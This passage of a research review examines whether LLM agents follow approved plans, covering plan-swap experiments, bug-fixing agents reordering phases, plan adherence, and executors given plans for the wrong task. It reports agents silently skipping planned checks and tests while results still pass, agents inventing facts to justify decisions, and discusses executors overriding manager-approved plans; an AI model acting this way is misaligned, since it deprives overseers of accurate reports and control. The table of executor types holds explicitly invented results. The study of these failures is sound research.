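The short runs end at the first relevant lookup, so they can't show whether following the priority helps or harms the customer. In their last experiment, Li and colleagues let the executors continue for up to 60 responses on 15 retail, 13 airline and 12 AgentDojo tasks. Each of the three executors did every task three times under each plan and three times without one, for a total of 1,080 complete runs.

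| Tasks and executor | Swap effect at the first lookup | Success, no plan | Success, plan A | Success, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 93.3 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Retail, Mini | 82.2 | 75.6% | 75.6% | 68.9% |
| Retail, Gemini | 97.8 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| Airline, Luna | 94.9 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 59.0% |
| Airline, Mini | 94.9 | 61.5% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Airline, Gemini | 100 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
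| AgentDojo, Luna | 91.7 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| AgentDojo, Mini | 83.3 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini | 33.3 | 100% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

The plans changed success by between −19.4 and +8.3 points compared with no plan, with both extremes on AgentDojo. On the customer-service tasks, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 points, and all twelve 95% intervals include or touch zero.

Small changes in success are expected here because both plans lead to the same two lookups, and the executor still has to deal with the customer and make the right changes afterwards. Gemini followed the airline priority in every run but completed only about a third of the tasks under either plan. Its failures must have had causes other than ignoring the priority, and a perfect swap effect doesn't show whether an executor is good at the job.

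However, the customer-service results don't prove that the two plans are equally good. Mini's success on the retail tasks was 6.7 points lower under plan B than under plan A, with an interval from 22.2 points lower to 6.7 points higher. Fifteen tasks are too few to rule out a loss of 22 points, which would matter to a manager.

The plans could also increase the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) needed for a task. Gemini used an average of about 91,000 tokens on an airline task without a plan. This rose by roughly half with either plan, to about 134,000 under plan A and 139,000 under plan B. Its average number of tool calls rose only slightly, from 10.6 to about 12, and that increase could be due to chance.

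Gemini's AgentDojo results are the clearest exception to the general pattern. Its swap effect was only 33 points, close to the 35 it had with full plans in the previous experiment, so the low result was probably not due to chance in one batch of runs. Gemini often began with a lookup that was neither A nor B. It could do the tasks without a plan, completing them in all 36 runs. With a plan, it made fewer tool calls and succeeded less often, in 31 of 36 runs under plan A and 29 of 36 under plan B.

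The plans may have interfered with a method that already worked. But Gemini had succeeded every time without a plan, so its score could only stay the same or fall, and 12 tasks in four shared environments are weak evidence for a general conclusion. The contrast with Gemini's near-perfect swap effects on customer-service tasks is more informative. An executor can follow priorities almost without fail in one setting and much less often in another, so a company can't assume that test results on retail orders will carry over to travel bookings.

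The simulated customers, as well as the executors, add some noise to the success rates. Mini played the customer, without seeing the plan or the results of the tool calls. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer in their retail tests made errors in 40% of conversations, with critical errors in 12%. Li and colleagues used a different model as the customer, so their error rate could be higher or lower, but some of the failures may not have been the executor's fault. Mini also judged part of the outcome in five of the 15 retail tasks, including its own runs as an executor. Programs scored the airline tasks by checking the database and what the agent told the customer, so those results are less vulnerable to a mistake shared by the executor and the judge.

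The plan stayed in the executor's context for the whole task, so the experiment can't show whether any difference in success between plans A and B came from the first lookup or from the plan's influence on later decisions. Li and colleagues scored the executor's first choice and the final result, but not how closely it followed the plan in between.

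## Do agents keep to a changed plan through a long task?

There is much less evidence about whether agents keep to a changed plan through a long task than about whether their first step follows it. In the experiment closest to a plan swap, researchers changed the order of work for agents that fix software bugs. One model kept to its old order. Another matched the new order, but it also tended to work that way without a plan. Studies that did not swap plans found that agents often skip steps or take them out of order, particularly when the plan is long.

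### Patching a bug before reproducing it

Liu and colleagues ran four models in SWE-agent, software that lets a language model read, edit and run a project's code. They used 497 real bug reports from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and a smaller set from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and designed to overlap less with the models' training data. The latest version of the study covers 21,120 runs (an earlier one had 16,991) in eight settings. One used the standard plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate). The others gave no plan, removed a phase, added a phase, changed the order, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

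The reordered plan keeps all four phases, but the agent patches the bug before reproducing it. This setting is the closest to an alternative valid plan, because an agent can still fix a bug in that order. The two plans are not equally good, though. A test written before the patch can confirm that the agent has found the right problem, while one written afterwards mostly helps to check the patch.

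Two of the models show how much the interpretation depends on default behavior.

| Input | DeepSeek-V3 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|
| Standard plan | Often skips phases or does them out of order | Navigates, reproduces, patches, validates |
| No plan | Mostly navigates, then patches | Mostly the same order as the standard plan |
| Reordered plan | Often goes straight from navigating to patching | Still reproduces before patching |

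DeepSeek-V3 could have matched the opening of the reordered plan even if it ignored the plan, so the match is weak evidence that the model was following the plan. A reproduction test written after the patch would be better evidence that the plan had an effect, because DeepSeek-V3 usually skipped reproduction when it had no plan. But if Liu and colleagues kept their default labeling rule, which counts any new test written after the patch as validation, their scores can't show whether DeepSeek-V3 wrote one.

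The standard plan is a better test of DeepSeek-V3 because it includes phases that the model tends to leave out. With that plan, the model sometimes reproduced the bug, often before navigating to the code, and it fixed more bugs than with no plan. The plan evidently influenced the model, though the model followed it loosely.

Devstral-small's behavior is much stronger evidence of a trained habit. It reproduced bugs before patching them under the standard plan, with no plan, and under a plan that reversed the order. On the bugs it fixed under the reordered plan, it carried out an average of 99% of the phases. If the default labeling rule applied, it must have written a reproduction test before changing the application code in well over 90% of those runs, which is too consistent to be random variation. Since the model also works in this order without a plan, the habit most likely comes from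 its training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that agents override a poor ordering in favor of one that works better for them. Their experiment can't rule this out, because reproducing the bug first does have an advantage. Routine may also play a part, judging by another setting in which the plan told agents to run the project's existing tests before navigating to the relevant code. GPT-5 mini did so, but Devstral-small navigated first and ran the tests afterwards. Plans still had some effect on Devstral-small. When its plan left out reproduction, the model often reproduced the bug anyway, but less consistently than with no plan.

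Reordering the phases had little effect on DeepSeek-V3's results. It fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, but the gain disappeared once Liu and colleagues accounted for random variation, with the success rate going from 38.3% to 38%. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed moderately fewer bugs. Devstral-small's decline is odd, since it didn't adopt the new order. It could be chance, or the conflict between the new plan and the model's usual order may have disrupted the work.

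The settings that remove or add phases help to show what the models do by default, but they do not replace the original plan with a comparable one. A plan with a missing phase is worse than the original, so an agent that restores the phase may be correcting a fault. A plan with an extra phase adds work but keeps all the old steps, so an agent that follows its old routine will match most of it. The fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs without the reproduction phase and in 413 runs with an added summary phase. Those runs often ended early, so they are poor evidence about whether the model would have followed the plan.

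Agents seem to depart from the plan more often on harder tasks. On 31 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, average compliance was 13% lower than on SWE-bench Verified. Agents gave up early on reproducing the bug, and many alternated between navigation and patching and never reached validation. At least one model could fix each of these bugs under the standard plan, so compliance may be even lower on bugs that none could fix.

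### Keeping to a self-written plan

Oota and colleagues had agents write their own plans and then act one step at a time, with the plan in context. A program checked whether each agent carried out all the checkable steps in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between. The tasks were household chores in AlfWorld, bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and web browsing in Mind2Web and WebArena. The table shows how often agents kept to the whole plan, as a range across three models (DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B).

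| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% | 4.2–11.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% | 0–3.6% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% | 5.4–32.5% |

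(The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on bug fixes. Some of the figures for long plans rest on few runs.)

Agents follow longer plans in full less often partly because one missed step makes the whole plan count as broken. An agent with a constant 85% chance of following each step would complete a 5-step plan in order 44% of the time and a 12-step plan 14% of the time. Some drops are too steep for this explanation. On AlfWorld, Gemma's rate fell from 49.6% for plans of four or five steps to 4.8% for plans of six or seven.

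But Gemma's longer plans also had a different structure. It kept 49.4% of its simple sequential plans for AlfWorld, which averaged 4.3 steps, and 0.8% of its hierarchical plans, which divided the task into subgoals and averaged 10 steps. The study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the more complicated structure or the difficulty of the tasks that call for it.

The percentages are also rough, because it is hard to decide whether a free-form trajectory keeps a plan. Two people who judged 100 AlfWorld trajectories agreed on 71%, a kappa of only 0.35. The program agreed with each person about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34.

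Oota and colleagues did not swap plans, so their study can't separate the plan's effect from the agent's habits. An agent that skipped a step might also have relied on the rest of the plan. Still, the low rates are a bad sign for plans from other sources, because a model's own plan likely reflects how it already works and should be easier to keep than one from a manager who wants the work done differently.

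Developers can write executors whose code enforces the plan's structure, and Oota and colleagues compared four of these. The simplest one writes a fixed plan and goes through it without revising it. Another revises the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical executor hands subgoals to separate workers. A search executor tries up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and has a judge choose the best attempt. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4:

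| Tasks | No plan | Plan only in context | Fixed plan, enforced | Best enforcing executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% (search) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) |

Enforcement alone doesn't explain the largest gains. For this model, enforcing a fixed plan helped somewhat on AlfWorld, made little difference on two benchmarks and hurt on WebArena. The search executor did far better on AlfWorld, and its extra attempts account for only a small part of the difference. When Oota and colleagues gave the unplanned agent three attempts and the same judge, its success there rose from 44.0% to 52.6%. But the search executor can carry out four plans when a manager has approved only one, and many real tasks, such as sending a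 payment, can't be restarted.

An enforcing executor can also follow a plan in order without finishing it. On SWE-bench Verified, the fixed-plan executor completed every step in only 1% of tasks with DeepSeek-V4 and 1% with Qwen. The limit of 24 actions per task probably contributed.

### Whether the plan's influence fades

An agent might drop later steps because the plan affects it less as the task goes on. Mehta and Datta, in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for such a change inside Llama-3.1-70B during 80 AlfWorld chores. Early in each task, they asked the model for a step-by-step plan, which then stayed in its context. They also replayed the same actions and observations with that request and the plan removed. Just before each action, they recorded the model's activations with the plan exchange in its history (*h*₁) and without it (*h*₀), and calculated

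contrast = 1 − cos(*h*₁, *h*₀).

The contrast is 0 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, and it increases as they diverge. Averaged over 15 layers of the model, it was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. But in an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B on 15 tasks, the contrast grew during the task and reached about 0.13, so it does not fade rapidly in all language models.

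Despite the fall in the Llama models, the plan may still have been guiding the agent. After the first action, both versions of the history contain that action and the thought that led to it, which the model wrote with the plan in its context. If the thought was that the agent has found the apple and now needs to heat it, both versions already contain the plan's next step, so the original plan adds less.

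The high value at the first action is also hard to interpret, because the history with a plan differs from the one without it in length, in the position of later text and in the pattern of the conversation. Mehta and Datta list the controls needed to isolate the effect of the plan's content: filler text of the same length, a plan with its steps shuffled, a paraphrase, and plans with parts removed. An alternative valid plan of the same length would be another useful control, since both histories would then contain a sensible plan and only its content would differ.

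They also examined 31 trajectories that a model judged to have departed substantially from the plan. In 74% of these, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the first departure. This doesn't show that a falling contrast predicts departures, because there was no comparison with trajectories that kept to the plan, where the contrast may fall just as early.

In a long task, the history can outgrow the amount of text a model can handle, so software has to delete or summarize older messages. In a separate test on AlfWorld, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, but in only 22.0% with just the initial instructions and the four most recent messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help (20.7%). An agent with a plan but no memory of its earlier actions may not know which step comes next. The comparison is only descriptive, because the methods kept different amounts of text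 and the surviving data don't allow error estimates.

### Repeating the plan

Repeating the plan during a task may help an agent that loses track of it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, DeepSeek-V3's compliance improved and the other three models' compliance stayed about the same. All four models fixed more bugs, so the reminders may have helped some of them in ways that the compliance score doesn't measure, such as by drawing them back from unrelated parts of the project.

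Mehta and Datta found no such benefit. On 30 AlfWorld tasks, repeatedly reinserting the plan changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. In their test with shortened histories, the success rate was 24.7% with an average of six reminders per run and 22.0% without reminders, a difference of four runs out of 150. The results may differ because fixing a bug fills the context with code and error messages, while the text game produces much shorter observations.

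The timing of a reminder could also matter. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a design report on the OpenDev agent, describes agents that run tests after each edit for the first few turns and then stop, although the instruction is still in their context. OpenDev's developers insert a short reminder just before the agent would otherwise go wrong. They warn that a reminder loses its effect if it appears at every step. This advice comes from building one system, and the report does not compare reminder schedules in a controlled test.

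None of these studies reminded a model of a plan that conflicted with its habits. Liu and colleagues' reminders contained the standard plan, which is close to what Devstral-small does anyway. Repeating the reordered plan would show whether reminders can overcome a habit or only help an agent keep to a routine it already has.

### When leaving the plan makes sense

A planner can't foresee everything, and an agent that learns something new may be right to change course. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should not try to maximize compliance for this reason. They inspected bugs that their agents fixed only when they had no plan. With the standard plan, the agents had written faulty reproduction tests and then patched the code again and again in an attempt to pass them. With no plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. An agent that noticed its test was wrong and abandoned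 it would have served the user better than one that persisted. (Liu and colleagues also suspect that some of the successful patches came from memory, because the models may have met these bugs in training.)

Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, tried to distinguish adaptation from loss of direction in much longer tasks. Their agents planned and built complete browser games, using about a thousand model calls on average. The researchers sampled operations from each quarter of a run, and a language model judged whether each one served the current goal and whether it followed the agent's first plan. On the largest tasks, all of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled operations followed the plan in the first half of the run. The share fell to 96.2% in the third quarter and 91.4% in the last, though every sampled operation still served the goal. Nearly all the work outside the plan was useful,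 and it typically covered features approved after the agent wrote the plan. GPT-6 Astra stayed at 100% on both measures throughout.

These rates look far better than those in Oota and colleagues' study, which used weaker models, but the two studies measure different things. Oota and colleagues used a program that requires every planned step, so it catches omissions. In Bai and colleagues' study, the reviewer checks only a sample of the operations the agent performed, so an agent could leave out a tenth of its plan and still score 100%. Their software also encouraged adherence by giving planned tasks to separate agents, reviewing each result against the specification and keeping a record of progress.

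In a study by Felder and colleagues, 16 developers each reviewed two plans, one in the built-in plan mode of a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) and one in Waypoint, a tool the researchers built for reviewing and editing plans. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. To look for omissions directly, the researchers traced 51 commitments that the developers had added during review, such as a particular test or a rule about how to write the code.

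| Planning method | Commitments followed | Commitments not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in plan mode | 11 | 7 |
| Waypoint | 31 | 2 |

All 32 programs passed the tests of the requested features, so the results alone would not have revealed the nine failures. Six of the seven failures with built-in plan mode involved planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. One developer had asked for a final comparison of the program with every requirement. The plan included it, but the agent's log contains no sign of the comparison outside the plan itself. In another case, the plan called for a shared module to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The agent created the module, connected it to one place, and edited others individually across 34 files.

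These commitments are more informative than an agent's own steps because a person requested them. They are still weaker evidence than a swap, since some of the agents might have done the same things without being asked. The two planning methods are also hard to compare because the developers added different numbers and kinds of commitments under each.

Users complain about departures from a plan far more often than about rigidity. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user reports of failures in delegated work. The agent departed from the expected course, for example from an agreed plan, in 763 reports (11.5%) and failed to adapt when circumstances changed in 35 (0.5%). These counts can't show how often departures are harmful, because users have little reason to report a sensible adaptation that worked.

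Judging a particular departure from the plan requires a record of what information the agent had at the time. For example, an agent might have an approved plan to take revenue amounts from the April, May and June invoices but use the ledger for May.

| What to look for in the record | Suggests adaptation | Suggests neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Observations before the change | The May invoice search returned an error | The executor never tried the May search, or the search worked |
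| A revised plan | The executor noted the error and proposed the ledger before using it | The plan never changed, or the explanation appeared only afterwards |
| Other runs of the task | It uses the invoices whenever the search works | It uses the ledger regardless |
| The rest of the plan | It returns to the invoices for June | It never returns to them |

No single row is conclusive, because an agent can respond sensibly to an error without explaining itself, and it can invent a reason for something it would have done anyway. Even a real adaptation may need the manager's approval. For example, if the manager wanted the invoices as an independent check on the ledger, the executor should stop and report the error.

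Developers can make agents produce some of these records as they work. The web agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* check after each subgoal whether the page shows the intended result. If a subgoal keeps failing, the agent decides whether the plan is still usable, then revises the remaining steps or writes a new plan. One round of replanning substantially improved success. A reviewer can then see which step failed and which plan was in force afterwards. Oota and colleagues' adherence judge scores an agent against its revised plan if the agent explicitly made one. Felder and colleagues recommend that the record also show what the agent left out or did not check, and keep the agent's account of its work separate from any independent check.

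By these standards, Devstral-small does not seem to have departed from the reordered plan to adapt to individual bugs, because it reproduced the bug first in almost every run that led to a fix. GPT-5 mini's behavior is harder to interpret. It often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, where the report tended to contain enough information to find the fault, and followed the standard plan more closely on hard ones. This could reflect sensible judgment or just habit, since the model also often skipped reproduction when it had no plan.

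A tester can investigate a case like this by changing the observation that might have justified the departure from the plan. For GPT-5 mini, the tester could take an easy bug report, remove the details that locate the fault, and check whether the model now reproduces the bug. In the revenue task, the tester would restart the executor just before the May search, make the search work, and repeat the run several times. If the executor still goes to the ledger, the search error was not the reason it departed from the plan.

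## What happens when the plan belongs to a neighboring task?

When the plan belongs to a neighboring task, plan-following is easy to detect because an executor that follows the plan does something the user didn't ask for. A low rate of plan-following is harder to interpret because the executor may be right to abandon the plan. In the experiments closest to this design, researchers gave models information, records or advice from other cases. The models often acted on information from the wrong case when the right information was missing. It is much less clear whether they would carry out a whole plan for the wrong task.

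### An exchange request with a return plan

Suppose a customer writes to an online shoe store, "Please exchange the shoes from my last order for the next size up." The tester replaces the approved exchange plan with a return plan, which would be a good plan if the customer had wanted a refund.

| Step | Exchange plan | Return plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Look up the order |
| 2 | Check that the next size is in stock | Check that the order is recent enough to return |
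| 3 | Record an exchange for the next size | Refund the full price |
| 4 | Send the customer a return label | Send the customer a return label |

The refund is the step to watch because an executor without a plan will almost never refund a customer who asked for a different size. If it issues a refund when given the neighboring task's plan, habit is a poor explanation. This step also avoids the default trap, since the default rate of refunds is close to zero and the removal effect and the swap effect for refunds are therefore nearly the same.

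Even a small test can give a clear result. If an executor issues no refunds in 100 runs without a plan, the 95% upper limit on its true refund rate is about 3% (3 divided by the number of runs). If it then issues 20 refunds in 100 runs with the return plan, that is far more than chance could explain.

Refunds are this rare only if the tester picks an order for which the next size is in stock at the same price. If the next size costs less, a normal exchange includes a partial refund. If it is out of stock, an executor with no plan might sensibly offer the money back. As in a same-task swap, the tester should also use a script to confirm that the return plan works on a copy of the order.

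This design needs only a related task with at least one different step, whereas a same-task swap needs a second route through the original task. Robot researchers do something similar when they give a robot an instruction for another task in a familiar scene. The drawback is that the plan conflicts with the request, so a store clerk who exchanges the shoes despite a return plan has done what the customer wanted.

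### What the executor can see

This test has two versions. In one, the executor sees both the exchange request and the return plan, and the test shows which it prioritizes. In the other, the tester removes the conflict, either by showing only the plan and the order number or by making the request vague enough to fit both plans, such as "The shoes from my last order don't fit. Can you help?" This version shows whether the executor follows the plan when nothing in the request contradicts it.

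Results with the explicit request are hard to interpret without results from the vague one. Suppose an executor sees the explicit request and exchanges the shoes in 95 of 100 runs, despite the return plan. It may have noticed the mismatch and chosen to follow the customer's request, or it may never use plans. If it issues refunds in most runs with the vague request, it can follow the return plan, and the explicit request stopped it from doing so. If it still makes exchanges, the plan has little influence on it in either version.

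The two ways of removing the conflict test slightly different things. An executor that sees only the plan has nothing else to guide it, so a high score shows little more than that it can carry out the steps. A vague request leaves the executor more freedom and makes the test harder. But it also makes refunds more common even without a plan, because some executors would offer one to any customer whose shoes don't fit. The tester again needs runs without a plan for comparison.

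It also helps to reverse the pair and give the executor a return request with an exchange plan. If developers trained the executor to be careful about paying out money, it might reject a return plan for that reason alone, but it would be less likely to reject an exchange plan for the same reason.

### Four outcomes

With the explicit request and the return plan, each completed run can end in one of four ways:

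- The executor *follows the plan* if it refunds the shoes and makes no exchange.
- It *follows the request* if it exchanges the shoes and refunds nothing.
- It *stops or asks* if it raises the mismatch before changing the order.
- It *mixes the two* if it does part of each, for example by refunding the price and also sending the larger pair.

Runs that fail for other reasons, such as a malformed tool call, belong in a separate column but still count toward the total. The invented results below assume no such failures. Each executor did 100 runs with the explicit request and 100 with the vague one, and received the return plan in every run.

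| Executor | Follows the plan | Follows the request | Stops or asks | Mixes the two | Follows the plan when the request is vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 96 |
| Plan-blind | 2 | 95 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Request-first | 2 | 94 | 2 | 2 | 95 |
| Objecting | 2 | 11 | 86 | 1 | 94 |
| Muddled | 2 | 30 | 4 | 64 | 71 |

If a report gave only the share of runs in which each executor followed the plan, the last four would all score 2%. A developer who saw only that figure might train all four to follow their plans more closely. That would help the plan-blind executor but could make the objecting executor worse, because it already follows plans that fit and objects to those that don't. The muddled executor is the most expensive of the five because it might give away 64 pairs of shoes, and the 2% figure doesn't show this.

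When the request is explicit, the four outcomes still can't distinguish the plan-blind executor from the request-first one, because their results are almost identical. They differ by 92 runs in the last column. Neither executor reported the mismatch, though a manager would probably want to know about it even if the executor made the right choice.

If an executor stops often when given the wrong plan, the tester should also count how often it stops when the plan fits the request. If the objecting executor also stopped in 80 of 100 runs with the exchange plan, it would tend to stop on exchange requests in general, and its 86 stops under the return plan would be weak evidence that it had detected a problem with the plan.

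The executor also needs someone to ask when the plan conflicts with the task. Some test programs end the run as soon as the model replies without calling a tool, which makes a sensible question look like a failure. A simulated manager can give a scripted answer such as "Please do the exchange." The tester should record the outcome before that answer arrives, because the answer resolves the conflict.

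Smaller traces of the plan are also worth recording. An executor might check whether the order is recent enough to return, which is a step from the return plan, and then exchange the shoes as the customer asked. This counts as following the request, but the extra check suggests that the plan had some influence.

The test can't issue real refunds, because an executor that follows the plan may do something nobody wanted, whereas both plans in a same-task swap do what the user wanted. The tester can use a simulated store and reset its records after every run, or intercept the refund call. If the intercepted call returns an error, the executor may respond by making the exchange instead, which moves a run from the first column to the second. If the program ends the run at the refund, the tester can't detect an executor that would have gone on to send the larger pair as well. Making the refund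 appear to succeed avoids both problems. Emails and return labels need the same treatment, because a real customer might act on them.

### Decisive information from the wrong event

Jia's (2026) experiment in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* resembles the version in which nothing in the input contradicts the plan. In each trial, a model chose one action from a short fixed list. One field in the prompt determined which action to choose, for instance by stating that the evidence selected a particular action. Jia replaced this field with one from a different event, which pointed to a different action. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max each did 120 trials under every condition, covering 20 types of task.

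| Result | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct action when given the right field | 100% | 100% |
| Acted on the field from the other event | 95.8% | 53.3% |
| Chose the correct action in spite of that field | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Did neither | 3.3% | 45.0% |
| Acted on the field from the other event, after an ownership check | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The models made single choices among four options (the paper's main benchmark used six), so the experiment can't show whether a model would carry out a multi-step plan from the wrong task. The models also had little chance of getting the right answer, because the replacement had removed the only field that contained it. The best available response was probably to hold off, but GPT-5.4-mini almost always acted on the wrong field.

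Qwen3-max's result shows why it matters to report more than one number. It acted on the wrong field about half as often as GPT-5.4-mini, but it hardly ever chose the correct action either, so the lower rate doesn't establish better judgment. The remaining 45% could include deliberate caution, confusion or both. The model might also have been able to see that the information was scrambled, because the prompt included the experimental condition, according to the paper's audit.

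In another condition, Jia left the right field in place and added an irrelevant suggestion. Both models chose correctly every time. This fits the idea that a model acts on misplaced information only when it lacks the right information. An executor that can see the exchange request might ignore a return plan in the same way. But a passing suggestion is much weaker than a manager-approved plan, so the comparison is limited.

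Tests on four open models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Mistral-7B) help show that the misplaced information did active harm. Removing the informative fields lowered accuracy by an average of 55 percentage points compared with the full prompt. Replacing the decisive information with that of another event lowered it by 89.5 points. If the only problem had been losing the right information, the two drops should have been closer.

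The ownership check in the last row of the table is a short program that looks up which event the decisive field came from. If that isn't the current event, the program defers the decision instead of accepting the model's action. It runs after the model has answered, so it didn't make the models any better at noticing the problem.

A store could attach a request number to each plan and refuse to run a plan whose number doesn't match the request. This would catch a plan that ended up with the wrong customer, but not a return plan written by mistake for the right customer and order, because all the numbers would match. To catch that mistake, a person or a model has to compare what the plan does with what the customer wants.

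Jia also tried a guard of this type on a more realistic task, in which six models read 300 bug reports and named the files that a programmer would have to change. The guard reduced serious errors, which included naming files that don't exist and acting on another report's information, by 18.4 percentage points. The models also found the right files slightly more often. They only had to locate files, so the result doesn't extend to a full repair.

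### Records and lessons from other tasks

Some agents keep notes on their earlier work and read them before starting a new task. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered these notes to test whether the agents relied on them. Some notes were *full records*, which list everything the agent observed and did on a similar task it completed. Others were *condensed lessons*, which give general advice drawn from such records, such as to refine a search that keeps returning unrelated results. Both resemble plans, since a full record gives concrete steps in order and a condensed lesson is written as guidance.

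The researchers emptied the full records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted parts of them, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols. They did this with four memory systems and nine sets of tasks.

The results on AlfWorld, the text game about household chores, show the overall pattern. The agents in this test worked as a team and shared a memory of records that people had selected and records from the agents' own runs.

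| Model | Change to the notes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Selected records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Steps shuffled in the agents' own records | 47.0% |

Irrelevant records lowered Qwen3-235B's success rate by more than 30 percentage points, while emptying the agents' own records lowered it by only 6.8 points. Turning the model's lessons into strings of symbols lowered it by 0.8 points, or one task out of 134.

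The contrast between records and lessons also appeared in most of the other tests in interactive environments. One memory system contained only lessons, so the agents could not rely on full records instead. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of web tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text made little difference. Zhao and colleagues concluded that agents may benefit from having a block of advice in the prompt without using its content.

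The experiments don't establish that an executor would ignore a written plan and follow a worked example, because they measured success and did not count which actions the agents took from the altered notes. An agent given records from an unrelated task might have done worse because it copied the wrong steps, or because it ignored the records and so missed the help that good ones would have given. Counting how often agents took an action that appears in the other task's record and almost never occurs otherwise, like the refund, would distinguish the two explanations.

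The irrelevant lessons were also much less specific than a plan for a neighboring task. One of them was "Literature contains various genres and styles." An agent can't act on that sentence, so it is no surprise that it did little harm. A return plan specifies a tool, an order and an amount. The original lessons were often vague too, which the researchers give as one reason agents made so little use of them. A specific plan could have much more influence than either kind of lesson.

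Some tasks are also unsuitable for this kind of test. On 100 questions that required facts from several articles, Qwen3-32B gave the exact answer 62% of the time with its original notes and 63% to 65% with altered records. The model probably knew enough to answer without the notes.

Lessons from earlier tasks sometimes distracted agents from the user's request. Zhao and colleagues collected web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them, then sorted the failures by cause. Distraction from the user's goal accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures for Qwen3-32B, depending on the website, and 19% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The percentages cover only this selected group of failures, so they don't show how often lessons distract an agent overall.

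One published example also casts some doubt on the sorting. A user asked what refund to expect for an order canceled in 2022. With the lessons, the agent reported the total of an order from October 2022, and the evaluation marked this as a failure. Without them, it reported $365.42 for a different order and passed. Another example in the same paper dates that second order to May 2023, so it can't have been canceled in 2022. The lessons may therefore have done less harm here than the evaluation suggests.

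Fu and colleagues (2026) studied imperfect guidance more directly in *Beyond Blind Following*. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, generates navigation, cooking and game environments and gives the agent guidance that varies in accuracy and relevance to the task. They also tested current agents on realistic websites, using noisy or incomplete instructions taken from demonstrations, and found critical failures.

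It is useful to vary a plan's accuracy and relevance separately because they call for different responses from the executor. If a plan is relevant but has a faulty step, the executor may be able to fix it by correcting that step. A plan for a neighboring task can be irrelevant even though every step is accurate, so the executor has to compare the whole plan with the request. An executor that is good at catching faulty steps could check every line of the return plan, find no errors, and wrongly issue the refund.

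### Whether the executor should follow the plan

One view is that an executor should carry out the plan that a person approved. The manager may know something the executor doesn't, such as that the manufacturer has recalled the shoes or that the customer has since phoned and agreed to take the money. The approved plan would then look like a mistake to an executor that had only the original message. Strict execution also makes the work predictable. If an executor can set aside any plan it considers mismatched, control over it depends on how good its judgment is, and a dishonest customer could word a request so that the store's approved procedure appeared not to apply.

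Evidence suggests that this judgment is often poor. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested eight agents on 750 decision tasks in a separate benchmark, also called MIRAGE. In 12.6% of runs, the agents used made-up facts to support their final decisions. An executor could reject a good plan because of a fact it had invented.

The other view is that an executor should object when the plan doesn't match the request. The manager approved the plan to serve the customer, and following it defeats that purpose if someone attached the wrong plan. Approval is also a weaker safeguard when managers check many plans quickly. The person carrying out the work may be the first to see the plan and the request together.

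The same study gives this view some support. Guidance on how to investigate improved the agents' investigations, but not their decisions when the evidence contradicted first impressions. An executor can therefore follow every step and still fail to act on what it finds. But if the agents' judgment is unreliable, that is also a reason for them to tell a person about the mismatch and let that person decide.

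Which response is best depends on how likely the plan is to be a mistake and on what each error would cost. Let *q* be the probability that the plan is a mistake, *L* the loss from carrying out a mistaken plan, *M* the loss from overriding a plan that the manager intended, and *c* the cost of asking. On average, following the plan costs *qL* and following the request costs (1 − *q*)*M*, so asking is best when

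*c* < min(*qL*, (1 − *q*)*M*).

Suppose that *L* is $40, *M* is $30 and a question costs $5 of the manager's time.

| Chance that the plan is a mistake | Cost of following the plan | Cost of following the request | Cost of asking | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
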